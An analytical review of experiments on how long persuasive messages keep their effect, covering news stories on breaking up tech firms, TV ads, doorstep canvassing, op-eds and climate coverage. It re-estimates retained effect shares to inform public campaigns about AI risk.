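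In the main survey by Arntz and colleagues, one group read that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, a claim supported by a study of robots in 17 countries. Reading this lowered worry about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that robots tend to shift jobs from less skilled to more skilled workers. This information had little effect because most people already believed it. Four weeks later, 2,225 of the 3,066 Americans answered a second survey that repeated some of the questions.

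At the second survey, the group that had read the reassuring evidence was still less worried about unemployment than the control group had been at the start. But the control group had become less worried too, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Arntz and colleagues point to an episode of *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver*, broadcast about a week before the second survey, which discussed automation and conveyed much the same message as their text. The group that had read about skilled and unskilled workers also grew less worried about unemployment, as one would expect if the episode's message had reached all the groups. Answering the same questions twice might also have reduced worry.

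This looks like catch-up, but the same averages could also mean that the effect of the text wore off within days and the programme then reassured both groups equally. Both changes would have happened between the surveys, so neither would have been measured. The researchers did not know who had watched the programme, so they could not separate the two explanations. If the belief would have lasted without the programme, one article may be enough for a campaign in a month without similar coverage. If it had already worn off, the campaign would have to keep repeating its message.

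The results on inequality are easier to interpret because the control group's views on which workers would suffer from automation hardly changed over the four weeks. The two texts' effects on these views at least partly disappeared, because the treated groups moved back. In this experiment, effects therefore seem to have shrunk both through the control group catching up and through the treated groups moving back, depending on whether the subject was in the news.

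The follow-up was also too small to estimate the remaining effects precisely. If its four groups were about equal in size, each had around 550 people. A survey that size would miss an undiminished effect of 0.15 standard deviations about 30% of the time, and would detect an effect half as large only about 25% of the time. The lack of a significant difference after four weeks is therefore weak evidence that the effect had disappeared.

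The second survey covered only beliefs, so the study has no later measure of support for policies. In the main survey, the reassuring evidence changed beliefs about unemployment but had no average effect on demand for redistribution, social assistance or labour market programmes. After reading it, people who were optimistic about technology wanted less government help, while those with neutral views wanted slightly more.

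## News stories on breaking up technology companies, remeasured after a week

In July 2021, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025, *Dynamic Persuasion*) ran two experiments on a question close to the regulation of AI. They showed Americans news stories for or against the US government breaking up large technology companies, then asked for their views immediately and again about a week later. These measurements can be used to calculate the share of the effect that remained, which is missing from Margalit and Raviv's article. The most persuasive story kept roughly half of its effect, though the margin of error is very wide.

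A campaign for AI regulation would also ask the government to act against powerful companies. The parties' usual views on regulation were a poor guide to opinion on breakups. In a January 2021 poll reported by Fortune (2021), 65% of Republicans wanted at least one large technology company broken up, compared with 40% of Democrats. The main difference from AI risk is that participants had used these companies' products for years and had probably heard some of the arguments, so they may have learned less from the stories than they would from a first warning about AI.

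In the text experiment, 3,816 people read two articles each. One group read articles supporting breakups, designed to look like they came from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, while another read articles opposing breakups in the style of Fox News, a right-leaning one. The control group read about grocery shopping. In the video experiment, 3,367 people watched a clip from MSNBC, a clip from Fox News or a cooking clip about a fried chicken sandwich. Everyone then chose which of nine companies federal regulators should break up. About a week later, they received the same questions without a new story. Only 38% of the text participants and 54% of the video participants returned, but Baum and colleagues found no systematic link between dropping out and the assigned story.

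### Results for the number of companies

The table compares the average number of companies chosen in each group with the control group's average. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Story | Immediate effect | Effect after about a week | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC video | +0.485 (0.357 to 0.613) | +0.229 (0.054 to 0.403) | 47% |
| Fox News video | -0.307 (-0.435 to -0.179) | -0.113 (-0.286 to 0.060) | 37% |
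| MSNBC text | +0.171 (0.031 to 0.310) | +0.241 (0.045 to 0.436) | 141% |
| Fox News text | -0.206 (-0.343 to -0.068) | Near zero | Near zero |

An effect of half a company is fairly large. In the poll reported by Fortune, support for a breakup ranged from 19% for Microsoft to 35% for Facebook, and respondents wanted to break up about 1.6 of the six listed companies on average. Judging from the confidence intervals, individual answers in the video experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.55 companies, so the immediate effect was about 0.3 standard deviations for the MSNBC video and 0.2 for the Fox video.

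A change in the control group does not seem to explain why the videos' effects shrank. In that group, 77% of people wanted to break up at least one company in each survey. Among those who had watched the Fox clip, the figure rose from 64% to 75%, back towards the control group's level. There was plenty of relevant news that month. According to the Pew Research Center, a court dismissed a federal and state lawsuit to break up Facebook in late June, leaving the option to refile in July, and President Biden signed an order promoting competition in the technology sector in early July.

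The share of an effect that remains after a week can depend heavily on the measure. The Fox video initially lowered the share of people choosing at least one company by 13 points. A week later this effect was 2 points, or 15% of its original size, whereas 37% of the effect on the number of companies chosen remained. The MSNBC video had no immediate effect on the share choosing at least one company (76%, against 77% in the control group). It seems to have persuaded people who already favoured some breakups to choose more companies.

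### How uncertain the 47% is

A retained share combines the errors of two estimates. If E0 is the immediate effect, R is the retained share, and s0 and s1 are the standard errors of the immediate and later effects, the standard error of R is approximately

√(s1² + R² × s0²) / E0

A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide. For the MSNBC video, the published intervals therefore give standard errors of 0.065 for the immediate effect and 0.089 for the later one. Putting these into the formula gives

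√(0.089² + 0.472² × 0.065²) / 0.485 = 0.194

The 95% confidence interval for the retained share extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 47%, from about 9% to 85%. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, its half-life could be anywhere from two days to a month.

This calculation treats the errors in the two estimates as unrelated, which makes the interval too wide. If the MSNBC group happened to include unusually many critics of large companies, both estimates would be too high, and the errors would partly cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the interval would be 16% to 79%.

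Most of the uncertainty comes from the follow-up, because so many participants did not return. But even if all 3,367 had returned, the simple formula would still give a wide interval, from about 18% to 76%.

Participants who returned may also have reacted differently to the video from those who didn't. The estimate of the immediate effect includes everyone in the first survey, while the later estimate includes only the 54% who came back. If the video initially moved the returning participants by 0.4 companies, they kept 57% of the effect. If it moved them by 0.6, they kept 38%. Using only returning participants for both estimates, as Coppock did, avoids this problem, and Baum and colleagues' public data should make that possible here.

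### An effect that seemed to grow

Taken literally, the 141% retained share for the MSNBC articles means that they had a larger effect after a week than on the day people read them. Psychologists once proposed that some messages have such a "sleeper effect", but Baum and colleagues note that recent research has found it only in limited circumstances.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The estimate rose by 0.07 companies, and the standard error of that change is about 0.12. If the true retained share were 50%, random error would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in seven.

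The formula used for the video gives an interval of -21% to 303% for the MSNBC articles, but that formula is unreliable when the immediate effect is this close to zero. Fieller's method, which is designed for ratios, gives about 25% to 820%. The articles could therefore have lost three quarters of their effect in a week, so this experiment alone is far from proving that news articles have lasting effects.

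Comparing the MSNBC and Fox groups with each other gives a more precise estimate. Because the two channels pushed opinion in opposite directions, the gap between the groups is larger than either channel's effect, and random variation in the control group doesn't affect it. In the video experiment, the gap was 0.792 companies immediately and 0.342 a week later, so 43% of it remained. If the Fox articles had no effect after a week, the gap in the text experiment fell from 0.377 to about 0.24, so 64% remained.

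Adding the gaps from both experiments gives a retained share of 50%, with an interval of roughly 26% to 74%. Baum and colleagues did not pool all three of their experiments because the designs and topics differed too much. The two combined here used the same question about the same companies. Their samples were not quite alike, since 59% of the text control group and 77% of the video control group wanted to break up at least one company. The combined figure is close to the 44% that Coppock found across political topics after about ten days.

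### Specific policies and general attitudes

Participants also answered broader questions about technology companies and related policies. Baum and colleagues combined these into an index of general attitudes, with a standard deviation of about 1. They conclude that changes in specific policy choices, such as which companies to break up, lasted better than changes in general attitudes. If so, a campaign could expect more lasting support for a particular AI law than for regulation in general.

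But a larger share of the effect remained for the general index than for the number of companies. The MSNBC video moved the index by 0.113 at first and by 0.088 a week later, so 78% of the effect remained, compared with 47% for the number of companies. For the Fox video, the shares were 55% and 37%. Comparing the two channels directly gives 64% and 43%. This 21-point difference has a standard error of about 25 points, so the data do not show that general attitudes lasted better either.

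The conclusion seems to be based on which later effects were statistically significant. After a week, the MSNBC video and articles both had significant effects on the number of companies, while none of the effects on the index were significant. But the video had initially moved the number of companies by about 0.3 standard deviations and the index by only about 0.1, so its effect on the number of companies could shrink more and still be significant. The MSNBC articles had no clear immediate effect on the index, so there was little effect to fade.

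Asking about a specific policy may still be a good idea, because a question that closely matches the message may show a larger immediate effect, which would make the retained share easier to estimate. The MSNBC stories argued for breakups, and the number of companies measures support for breakups.

Baum and colleagues also found signs that effects faded less among people who said they preferred partisan news to entertainment. These are the people most likely to come across such stories in ordinary life. But splitting the samples by preference left too few people in each group for a precise comparison.

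### Three waves of opinion on marijuana

The experiments on technology companies followed an earlier one on legalising marijuana, which tested how long an effect lasts and whether a second story adds to it. In November 2017, 7,385 Americans took the first of three weekly surveys. In the first two surveys, half the participants chose between an MSNBC article for legalisation, a Fox News article against it and an article about grocery shopping. The other half received one of the three at random. The third survey, which 4,501 people completed, contained no article.

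To study how long the effect lasted, Baum and colleagues looked at people who received a random article in the first week and could choose freely in the second. Those assigned the Fox article were 0.133 standard deviations more opposed to legalisation than the control group (interval -0.003 to 0.269). The effect was almost the same a week later and 0.211 after two weeks. The MSNBC article had a smaller immediate effect of 0.064 in the other direction, which was not statistically significant and was near zero by the second week.

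The Fox result would give a retained share of 159% after two weeks, but it has the same weakness as the result for the MSNBC articles on technology. The immediate effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the apparent growth of 0.078 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10. Participants could also read another political article in the second week. The first article did not significantly change which one they chose, so the second article probably did not create the lasting effect, but it could have strengthened or weakened it. Unlike the two later experiments, this one was not preregistered.

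### Measuring how exposures add up

Most campaigns hope to reach people more than once. Testing whether a second story adds anything requires comparing people who saw two stories with people who saw one. In the marijuana experiment, 1,192 people received a random article in both weeks, but they were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox articles was estimated at anywhere from -4.97 to 5.65 times the effect of one.

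Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a better experiment would need. They assumed that one Fox article has the effect they had measured, that two have twice that effect, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| All nine combinations of articles | 36,439 |
| Five groups: none, one or two articles from each channel | 20,244 |
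| Three groups: none, one or two articles from Fox News | 12,146 |

Baum and colleagues think a second story would probably add less than the first, as it did in an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky that they cite. If the second story adds half as much, the difference to be detected is half as large, and the three-group design needs four times as many people, or almost 49,000. The MSNBC story had a weaker effect than the Fox story, so it would need a larger sample even under the original assumptions. Baum and colleagues conclude that experiments with realistic sample sizes cannot show how exposures add up without strong modelling assumptions.

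That may be too pessimistic. Their figures come to about 4,050 people per group, whereas the standard formula for comparing two averages gives about 800 for the same effect and a standard deviation of 0.95. They presumably allowed for more uncertainty than the formula does, so 800 is best treated as a minimum. Their own MSNBC video moved the number of companies by about 0.3 standard deviations, although they doubt that a message could have a much larger effect than the Fox article on marijuana, which moved opinion by about 0.14. The required sample shrinks with the square of the effect, so a message as strong as the video would reduce the 12,146 people to about 2,400, provided a second viewing added as much as the first. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment of about this size, with 2,588 participants, that compared one climate message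 with three.

A larger sample does not solve the problem of people dropping out because they have seen too many messages. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) had this problem in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, where they showed people up to six political adverts and surveyed them again about ten days later. They showed the control groups product adverts to keep the tasks similar. In one experiment with about 2,660 people, 97% of the control group finished the survey containing the adverts, compared with 94% of those assigned six political ones. About ten days later, the figures were 70% and 67%.

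A gap of three points can matter because the effects of adverts are often small too. If the missing 3% would have scored two points higher or lower than everyone else on a seven-point scale, their absence would shift the group's average by 0.06 points. Coppock and colleagues found a wide range of plausible effects when they allowed for the possible bias. An experiment on repeated warnings about AI could have the same problem.

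Testing a whole series of messages against no messages is much easier than testing what each extra message adds. If two messages have twice the effect of one, detecting their combined effect takes only a quarter as many people per group as detecting the added effect of the second. Coppock and colleagues used this approach in Minnesota, where two left-leaning organisations contacted a random half of about 30,000 residents by postcard, phone and text message. The campaign's effect on party identification was 0.007 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.028. Party loyalty is unusually hard to change, so this result is weak evidence of how far a similar campaign would move opinion on AI. A campaign could use this design to learn whether its full programme worked, but not whether half as many messages would have worked just as well.

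## Television advertising and doorstep conversations in real campaigns

In most survey experiments, participants have to read or watch the message. In a field experiment, researchers instead randomise part of a real campaign, such as when an advertisement starts in each region or which homes get a visit. Field experiments on television advertising have found effects that disappeared within days, while one on doorstep conversations found an effect that lasted at least three months.

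### A governor's advertisements in Texas

In January 2006, Rick Perry's re-election campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when his television advertisements would start in 18 media markets (areas that share the same local stations) and how often they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of the experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The main television advertisement showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about being proud of the state.

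Every day, interviewers phoned randomly chosen voters in each market and asked whom they would vote for, without mentioning the advertisements. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. In the week after, the effect was -0.17 points. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

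*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reports that the advertising behind this result amounted to ten viewings per household per week, so each viewing was worth about half a point while the campaign lasted. The estimate for the following week is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4 points according to Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), so about half of the effect could have remained.

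Perry's advertisement also gave viewers little new information, and the effects of such messages were the least lasting in Coppock's experiments. Advertisements about policies might have more lasting effects, but the first field experiment on them found little sign of this. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest groups' advertisements about either immigration or protecting transgender people from discrimination. Some voters answered a survey while the advertisements were running, and others one or three days after they stopped. Three of the four advertisements barely changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth had disappeared a day after it stopped running. Voters did remember the advertisements, including a fact from one of them.

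### How fast the effects of advertising fade

The Texas experiment compared whole weeks, so it can't show how much of an effect is left after two or four days. Hill and colleagues tried to estimate this from about 12,000 telephone interviews during the 2000 presidential campaign. They matched each person to the advertisements that had run in their area on the day of the interview and each of the previous 42 days. They did the same for 3,002 people in the Midwest before the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House of Representatives.

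They put the half-life of an advertisement's effect at about four days in the presidential race and one to two days in the others. But the answer depends on the assumed shape of the decay. The curve that best fitted the presidential data has this form, where t is the number of days since the advertisement ran:

Share remaining = e^(-0.494 × √t)

This curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. It reaches one half after two days, while a constant-rate curve that fitted almost as well takes about ten. The table shows the shares that the published estimates imply.

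| Days since the advertisement | President, best-fitting curve | President, constant rate | Lower races, constant rate (best-fitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 93% | 48% |
| 4 | 37% | 75% | 5% |
| 7 | 27% | 61% | Under 1% |
| 42 | 4% | 5% | 0% |

Simpler comparisons, which assume no particular curve, support the rapid early fall. In the presidential race, each viewing of an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as one in the previous six weeks.

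These results are observational, because the campaigns chose where and when to advertise. Hill and colleagues adjusted for differences between areas and weeks, and for the doorstep and telephone campaigning that often accompanies advertising. As a check, they also looked for an effect among people who said they never watched television news, who should have seen few of the advertisements, and found no significant one. But there were only 864 such people, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as everyone else's.

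Small leftover effects can add up if the advertising continues. Hill and colleagues considered a candidate whose advertisements are seen twice a day per household for six weeks, while the opponent's are seen once. In a presidential race, the last week of advertising would add 1.9 points to the candidate's support and the previous five weeks together another 2.1. In the lower races, the last week would add 4.9 points and the previous five almost nothing.

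A short-lived effect can still matter if it occurs just before a vote. In county results from 2000, advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those shown in the preceding six weeks. An effect that lasts two days could therefore help a group campaigning for an AI law on the ballot, but not a group trying to make the public permanently more concerned about AI.

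### Stored judgements and recalled messages

Hill and colleagues explain the fading by distinguishing two ways in which people form opinions. In online processing, a viewer who sees an advertisement about a candidate's record on schools immediately thinks a little better of the candidate and stores that judgement, which can last after the advertisement is forgotten. In memory-based processing, the viewer forms no judgement until an interviewer calls, and then puts together an answer from whatever comes to mind, so the advertisement affects the answer only while it is easy to recall.

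Storing a judgement takes some effort, and few people think hard about advertisements. Hill and colleagues therefore expected a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts, which is roughly what they found in the presidential race. They also found that less educated voters reacted more strongly than moderately educated voters, but for a shorter time.

The researchers did not test the explanation directly by asking voters what they remembered or whether they had formed a judgement while watching. The same curve would appear if everyone had stored a judgement at first but only some viewers soon heard convincing replies from the other side.

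Laboratory studies that Hill and colleagues review give more direct evidence and suggest that both processes occur. In a study by Lodge and colleagues, people read a list of a fictitious candidate's positions and later rated the candidate. Their ratings reflected all the positions, including those they could no longer recall, so they must have stored a judgement. But when Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks, which is closer to a real campaign, each week's new position dominated the ratings. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman on urban growth, most of the opinion change had disappeared after 21 days, except among the few people who most enjoyed thinking hard.

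If this account is right, surveys may make effects last longer. Someone who watches a video about AI at home rarely has to give an opinion afterwards, but a survey participant must estimate the chance of extinction straight away and may remember the judgement behind that estimate. The voters in Texas had no such prompt between seeing the advertisements and answering the phone, which may partly explain why less of the effect seemed to last there. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants for their opinion right after the message, and everyone a month later.

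### Ten-minute conversations in Miami

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Two gay and transgender rights organisations feared a backlash and sent canvassers to talk to voters at home. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether these conversations, which lasted about ten minutes, reduced prejudice.

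The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey, and 1,825 did so. They randomly assigned about half of the respondents to a conversation about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling. Across the two groups, 501 people came to the door, and they received further surveys after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. Canvassers introduced the topic only after someone had opened the door, so comparing only the people who answered kept the groups similar. The surveys appeared to be part of a general university study and included dozens of unrelated questions, which should have kept demand effects small.

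Broockman and Kalla found that the conversations raised people's ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' average ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On an index of several questions about transgender people, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant in all four follow-up surveys. The conversations worked among both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Of the 501 people, 385 (77%) answered the last survey.

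The effect on support for the anti-discrimination law is less certain. There was none after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the other group. They registered this reasoning in advance and added a definition to the question from the six-week survey onwards. At six weeks, the group that had talked about transgender people was 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from -3 to +3. At three months, the difference was 0.30 points, which is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction.

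During the six-week survey, everyone also watched a real television advertisement attacking a similar law. Support fell in both groups, but the difference between them remained. By three months, support in both groups had returned to its earlier level. The advertisement's effect seems to have faded while the effect of the conversation lasted, among the same people and on the same law. Because everyone saw an advertisement, its effect can only be judged by comparing support before and after, but the pattern fits the results from Texas.

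### Why the conversations may have lasted

Canvassers did several things that should encourage voters to think carefully and so form a stored judgement. They told voters they might have to vote on the law, asked them to explain their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and to consider whether transgender people's experience was similar. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

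Broockman and Kalla say they can't be certain which of these elements produced the effect or made it last. Everyone in the treated group was meant to have the whole conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of explaining one's views, recalling a personal experience, and simply talking to a friendly stranger.

The same two researchers published three more experiments in 2020, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations that included a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is a small effect, equal to 2 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. The comparison is good evidence that the stories mattered, but weaker evidence about why the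 effect lasted, because the arguments produced no initial effect whose fading could be compared.

### Doorstep conversations before general elections

Face-to-face contact does not always have lasting effects. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own, in which canvassers from an experienced organisation talked to voters about candidates. From the earlier experiments, they estimate that contact within two months of a general election changes the choice of about one voter in 800, and at most one in 175. After adding their own studies, they estimate that personal contact in that period has an effect of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval: -0.50 to 1.66).

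Contact several months before the election often changed voters' preferences at first. In four cases researchers measured opinion again later, and in three of those they also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the approximate effects in percentage points.

| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
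|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | -0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio senator, canvassing | 5.9 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

The average effect fell from 5.0 points to 0.2, a retained share of 4%. But the formula used for the news stories about technology companies gives a 95% interval from about -47% to 55%. That interval includes the 44% that Coppock found, so these four studies don't clearly contradict his result. Chance may also have inflated some of the early effects, making the retained share look too low.

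Kalla and Broockman attribute the fading to party labels and competing messages. As an election approaches, voters learn from the media most of what a canvasser could tell them, and most return to their usual party. Learning from the media is a form of catch-up, and would also explain why the same contact failed close to the election, when canvassers had little new to tell people.

Some evidence suggests that campaigns may persuade more people when voters can't rely on party labels. Campaigns changed votes in ballot measures and primary elections, where voters can't simply follow their party. In North Carolina, leaflets that canvassers left at homes raised support by 0.18 standard deviations in a judicial race without party labels, and by a statistically insignificant 0.07 in the race for governor.

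There is much less evidence on how long effects last without party labels. Before a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing raised support for one candidate by about 11 points a week later and by 9 points in the last week of the campaign. These estimates imply that about 80% of the effect remained, but the second is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The ballot-measure experiments all took place close to the vote, so they did not test whether early persuasion would have lasted until then.

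### Which case AI risk resembles

Like the subject of the Miami conversations, AI risk is something many people have not thought about much. They may not know the terms, so a campaign can tell them something new. Party cues are also weaker than in an election for governor, although liberals and conservatives have begun to diverge. If one party made AI regulation a central promise, or if a campaign asked people to vote for a candidate because of it, results from general elections would be more relevant.

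But the Miami canvassers could appeal to the experience of being judged for being different, which almost everyone has had. Human extinction has no obvious equivalent. A canvasser could more easily ask about a job lost to software or a child's use of chatbots, but this might raise concern about those problems without changing views on extinction. The Miami experiment also measured feelings towards a group of people, and changes in those feelings may not last as long, or may last longer, than changes in an estimate of a probability.

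Most people would encounter a message about AI more as they do a television campaign than a doorstep conversation, seeing a short video or advertisement, thinking about it briefly and then hearing other views. The policy advertisements are a better guide than Perry's because, like a message about AI risk, they argued about an issue and not a candidate. Their effects were small or gone within a day. However, immigration and transgender rights were already more familiar and divisive than AI risk.

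Doorstep conversations would also be hard to offer to a whole country. In Miami, 56 canvassers reached 501 people, all of whom had already agreed to take a survey, and about half of those conversations were about recycling. AI chatbots can hold far more conversations in which people explain their views, and researchers have tracked the effects of some of these conversations for months.

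## Newspaper opinion pieces and climate science reporting

Reaching people with an article costs far less than talking to them at their door, but some articles' effects have lasted much longer than others'. In one experiment, about half of the effect of newspaper opinion pieces remained after a month. In another, news reports on climate science made readers' beliefs more accurate, but the gain faded within weeks, and articles sceptical of climate science almost eliminated it.

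### Five opinion pieces

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five opinion pieces that took libertarian positions and had appeared in national publications such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which paid the participants but had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

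The researchers recruited 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to read one of the pieces or nothing. Everyone then answered questions on all five topics. The researchers asked the questions again after 10 days, when 84% returned, and after 30 days, when 69% did, without showing the article again. Return rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers ran almost the same experiment on people who work in politics and policy. They emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and financial professionals, of whom 2,181 took part without payment. About ten days later, 1,358 of them (62%) answered again. This sample was smaller, so they left out the piece on climate change.

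The table shows the immediate effects in standard deviations. Each is based on four or five questions about the topic of the piece. The averages come from the *Errata* to the article.

| Argument of the piece | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street bankers do useful work | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Veterans should get vouchers for private health insurance | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Users should pay for railways, not taxpayers in general | 0.50 | 0.30 |
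| A flat tax should replace the tax code | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Politicians bully scientists who question alarm about the climate | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

These are large effects for two to four minutes of reading. The MSNBC video on technology companies shifted its main measure by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Each piece had little effect on opinions about the other topics, which suggests that readers responded to its particular argument rather than becoming more libertarian in general. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the author's view, Democrats by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale and Republicans by 0.88.

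### Why half of the effect may have lasted

After ten days, about half of the effect remained among both the public and the professionals. Among the public, who took the third survey, the effect barely shrank after that and was about 0.26 standard deviations at day 30.

Coppock and colleagues had expected the decline to continue. Their tentative explanation is that the immediate effect had two parts. An article about mismanagement in veterans' hospitals, for example, brings those failings to mind, so readers give them more weight than usual when asked about veterans a minute later. This part disappears once readers think about other things. But readers have also learned facts and arguments, which can still influence their answers a month later. Coppock's wider set of experiments supports this explanation, since messages that supplied information kept far more of their effect than messages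 that brought something familiar to mind.

The temporary part could also be a demand effect. Coppock and colleagues argue that an effect lasting a month is unlikely to be a demand effect, and they gave half of those who returned at ten days a distracting task, partly to make it harder to remember earlier answers. However, their later surveys came from the same researchers and repeated the same questions, so some of the half of the effect that lasted may come from people trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. Margalit and Raviv, by contrast, disguised their final survey as the work of a different employer.

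Participants answered no questions between the first day and the tenth, so the temporary part of the effect could have faded over several days or within an hour. For a campaign, how quickly it faded matters less than the effect's stability from day ten to day thirty. If other articles follow the same pattern, a survey at ten days would predict the effect at thirty days fairly well, while a survey on the first day would overstate it by a factor of two.

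The study of newspaper opinion pieces can't independently confirm Coppock's average of 44%, because Coppock's online appendix lists it among the 18 experiments behind that average.

Coppock and colleagues estimate that an opinion piece costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. But they count changes on the day of reading, so if half of these last, each lasting change costs between $1 and $6. Even a widely read piece reaches only about 0.2% of American adults. If it persuades a tenth of them, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, and this shift shrinks to 0.01 points after a month.

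### News reports on climate science

Nyhan, Porter and Wood found much less lasting effects in a study that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2022. In the autumn of 2020 they ran a series of four surveys, the last of which 2,898 Americans answered. The Global Plant Council's *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly*, a copy of Ohio State University's press release, describes the design. The first survey contained real news articles that reflected the scientific consensus on climate change. In the second and third, participants read one of the following:

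- another science article
- an opinion article sceptical of climate science
- an article about the political conflict over climate change
- an article on an unrelated subject

The fourth survey contained no article. Throughout, the researchers asked whether climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, and whether the government should do more about it.

Right after reading the science articles, people were more likely to hold accurate beliefs and to support government action. This was true even of Republicans and people who initially rejected the idea that humans are changing the climate. But the effects shrank quickly in the later surveys. Wood said that accurate reporting "recedes from people's frame of reference very quickly". This fading seems similar to the temporary part of the opinion pieces' effect.

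The sceptical articles did further damage, and Porter says in the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* that they "all but eliminated" the benefit of the science coverage. The sceptical articles had a stronger effect on Republicans. Articles about the political conflict had no measurable effect, so hearing that politicians disagree seems to do less harm than reading an argument against the science.

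### Separating decay from reversal

An effect can shrink because time passes or because people meet an opposing message. Nyhan and colleagues could separate the two because, after the science coverage, some participants read a sceptical article and others read something unrelated. Suppose a science article raises belief in climate change by 6 points. A few weeks later, people who have since read an unrelated article are 2 points above the control group, while people who have read a sceptical article are level with it. The second group has lost 6 points, 4 to decay and 2 to the sceptical article. Without the first group, the researchers might have attributed all 6 to the sceptical article.

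Even then, the science article may be making a difference. A sceptical article can also lower belief among people who did not read the science article. If it lowers their belief by 2 points, those who read both articles are still 2 points ahead of those who read only the sceptical one. Similarly, in Miami, the attack advertisement lowered support for the anti-discrimination law in both groups but did not change the difference between them. When the opposing message reaches everyone, a campaign should compare people who have seen both messages with people who have seen only the opposing one.

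*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment with 2,167 people. A message saying that nearly all climate scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points, and a false message denying the consensus lowered them by 9 points. When people saw both, the effects roughly cancelled out, although adding them together would have predicted a gain of 11 points. The false message therefore lowered estimates more among people who had just learned about the consensus, perhaps because their estimates were higher to begin with.

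But people who saw both messages still gave estimates about 9 points higher than those who saw only the false one. By that comparison, about 45% of the first message's effect remained. There was no delay, so the loss reflects reversal by the false message rather than decay over time.

In the same experiment, warning people in advance about attempts to mislead them protected part of the gain. A campaign could use this method by describing and answering likely objections before readers hear them elsewhere. The protection would have to last until the opposing message arrives, but the researchers did not measure how quickly it wears off.

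### Why the two results differ

The topic alone can't easily explain the difference, because one of the five opinion pieces was also about climate change. In it, the atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen defended those who challenge alarming claims. It had the smallest immediate effect of the five, but Coppock and colleagues report that roughly half of each piece's effect remained. The effect of a sceptical opinion piece on climate therefore seems to have lasted better than that of accurate climate news. This is only weak evidence, because by the formula used for the technology stories, the retained share for this piece could be anywhere from about zero to 100%.

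Readers' familiarity with the message may matter more. By 2020 most Americans had often heard that humans are warming the planet, so an article repeating it would mainly have reminded them. Few had probably considered whether passengers should pay more of the cost of railways, so the opinion piece about that could teach them something. If reminders fade and new information lasts, that would explain why the science articles lost more of their effect.

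Opposing messages outside the experiment could have had the same result. The climate study took place during a presidential campaign in which the candidates disagreed about climate policy. Participants who read only unrelated articles in the later surveys could still have seen sceptical claims in the news, and any resulting loss would have been counted as decay. Someone who had read about railway funding was less likely to come across opposing arguments in the following month. Familiarity and everyday exposure to opposing messages seem the most plausible explanations, but no experiment has varied them separately.

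Opposing claims can influence even people with firm opinions. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found that people who accept climate science judged sceptical claims to be truer after seeing them more than once. They still found claims that matched their own views more believable, but repetition increased belief in both kinds of claim to a similar extent. People who already worry about AI could therefore become less concerned if they repeatedly hear claims that play down its risks.

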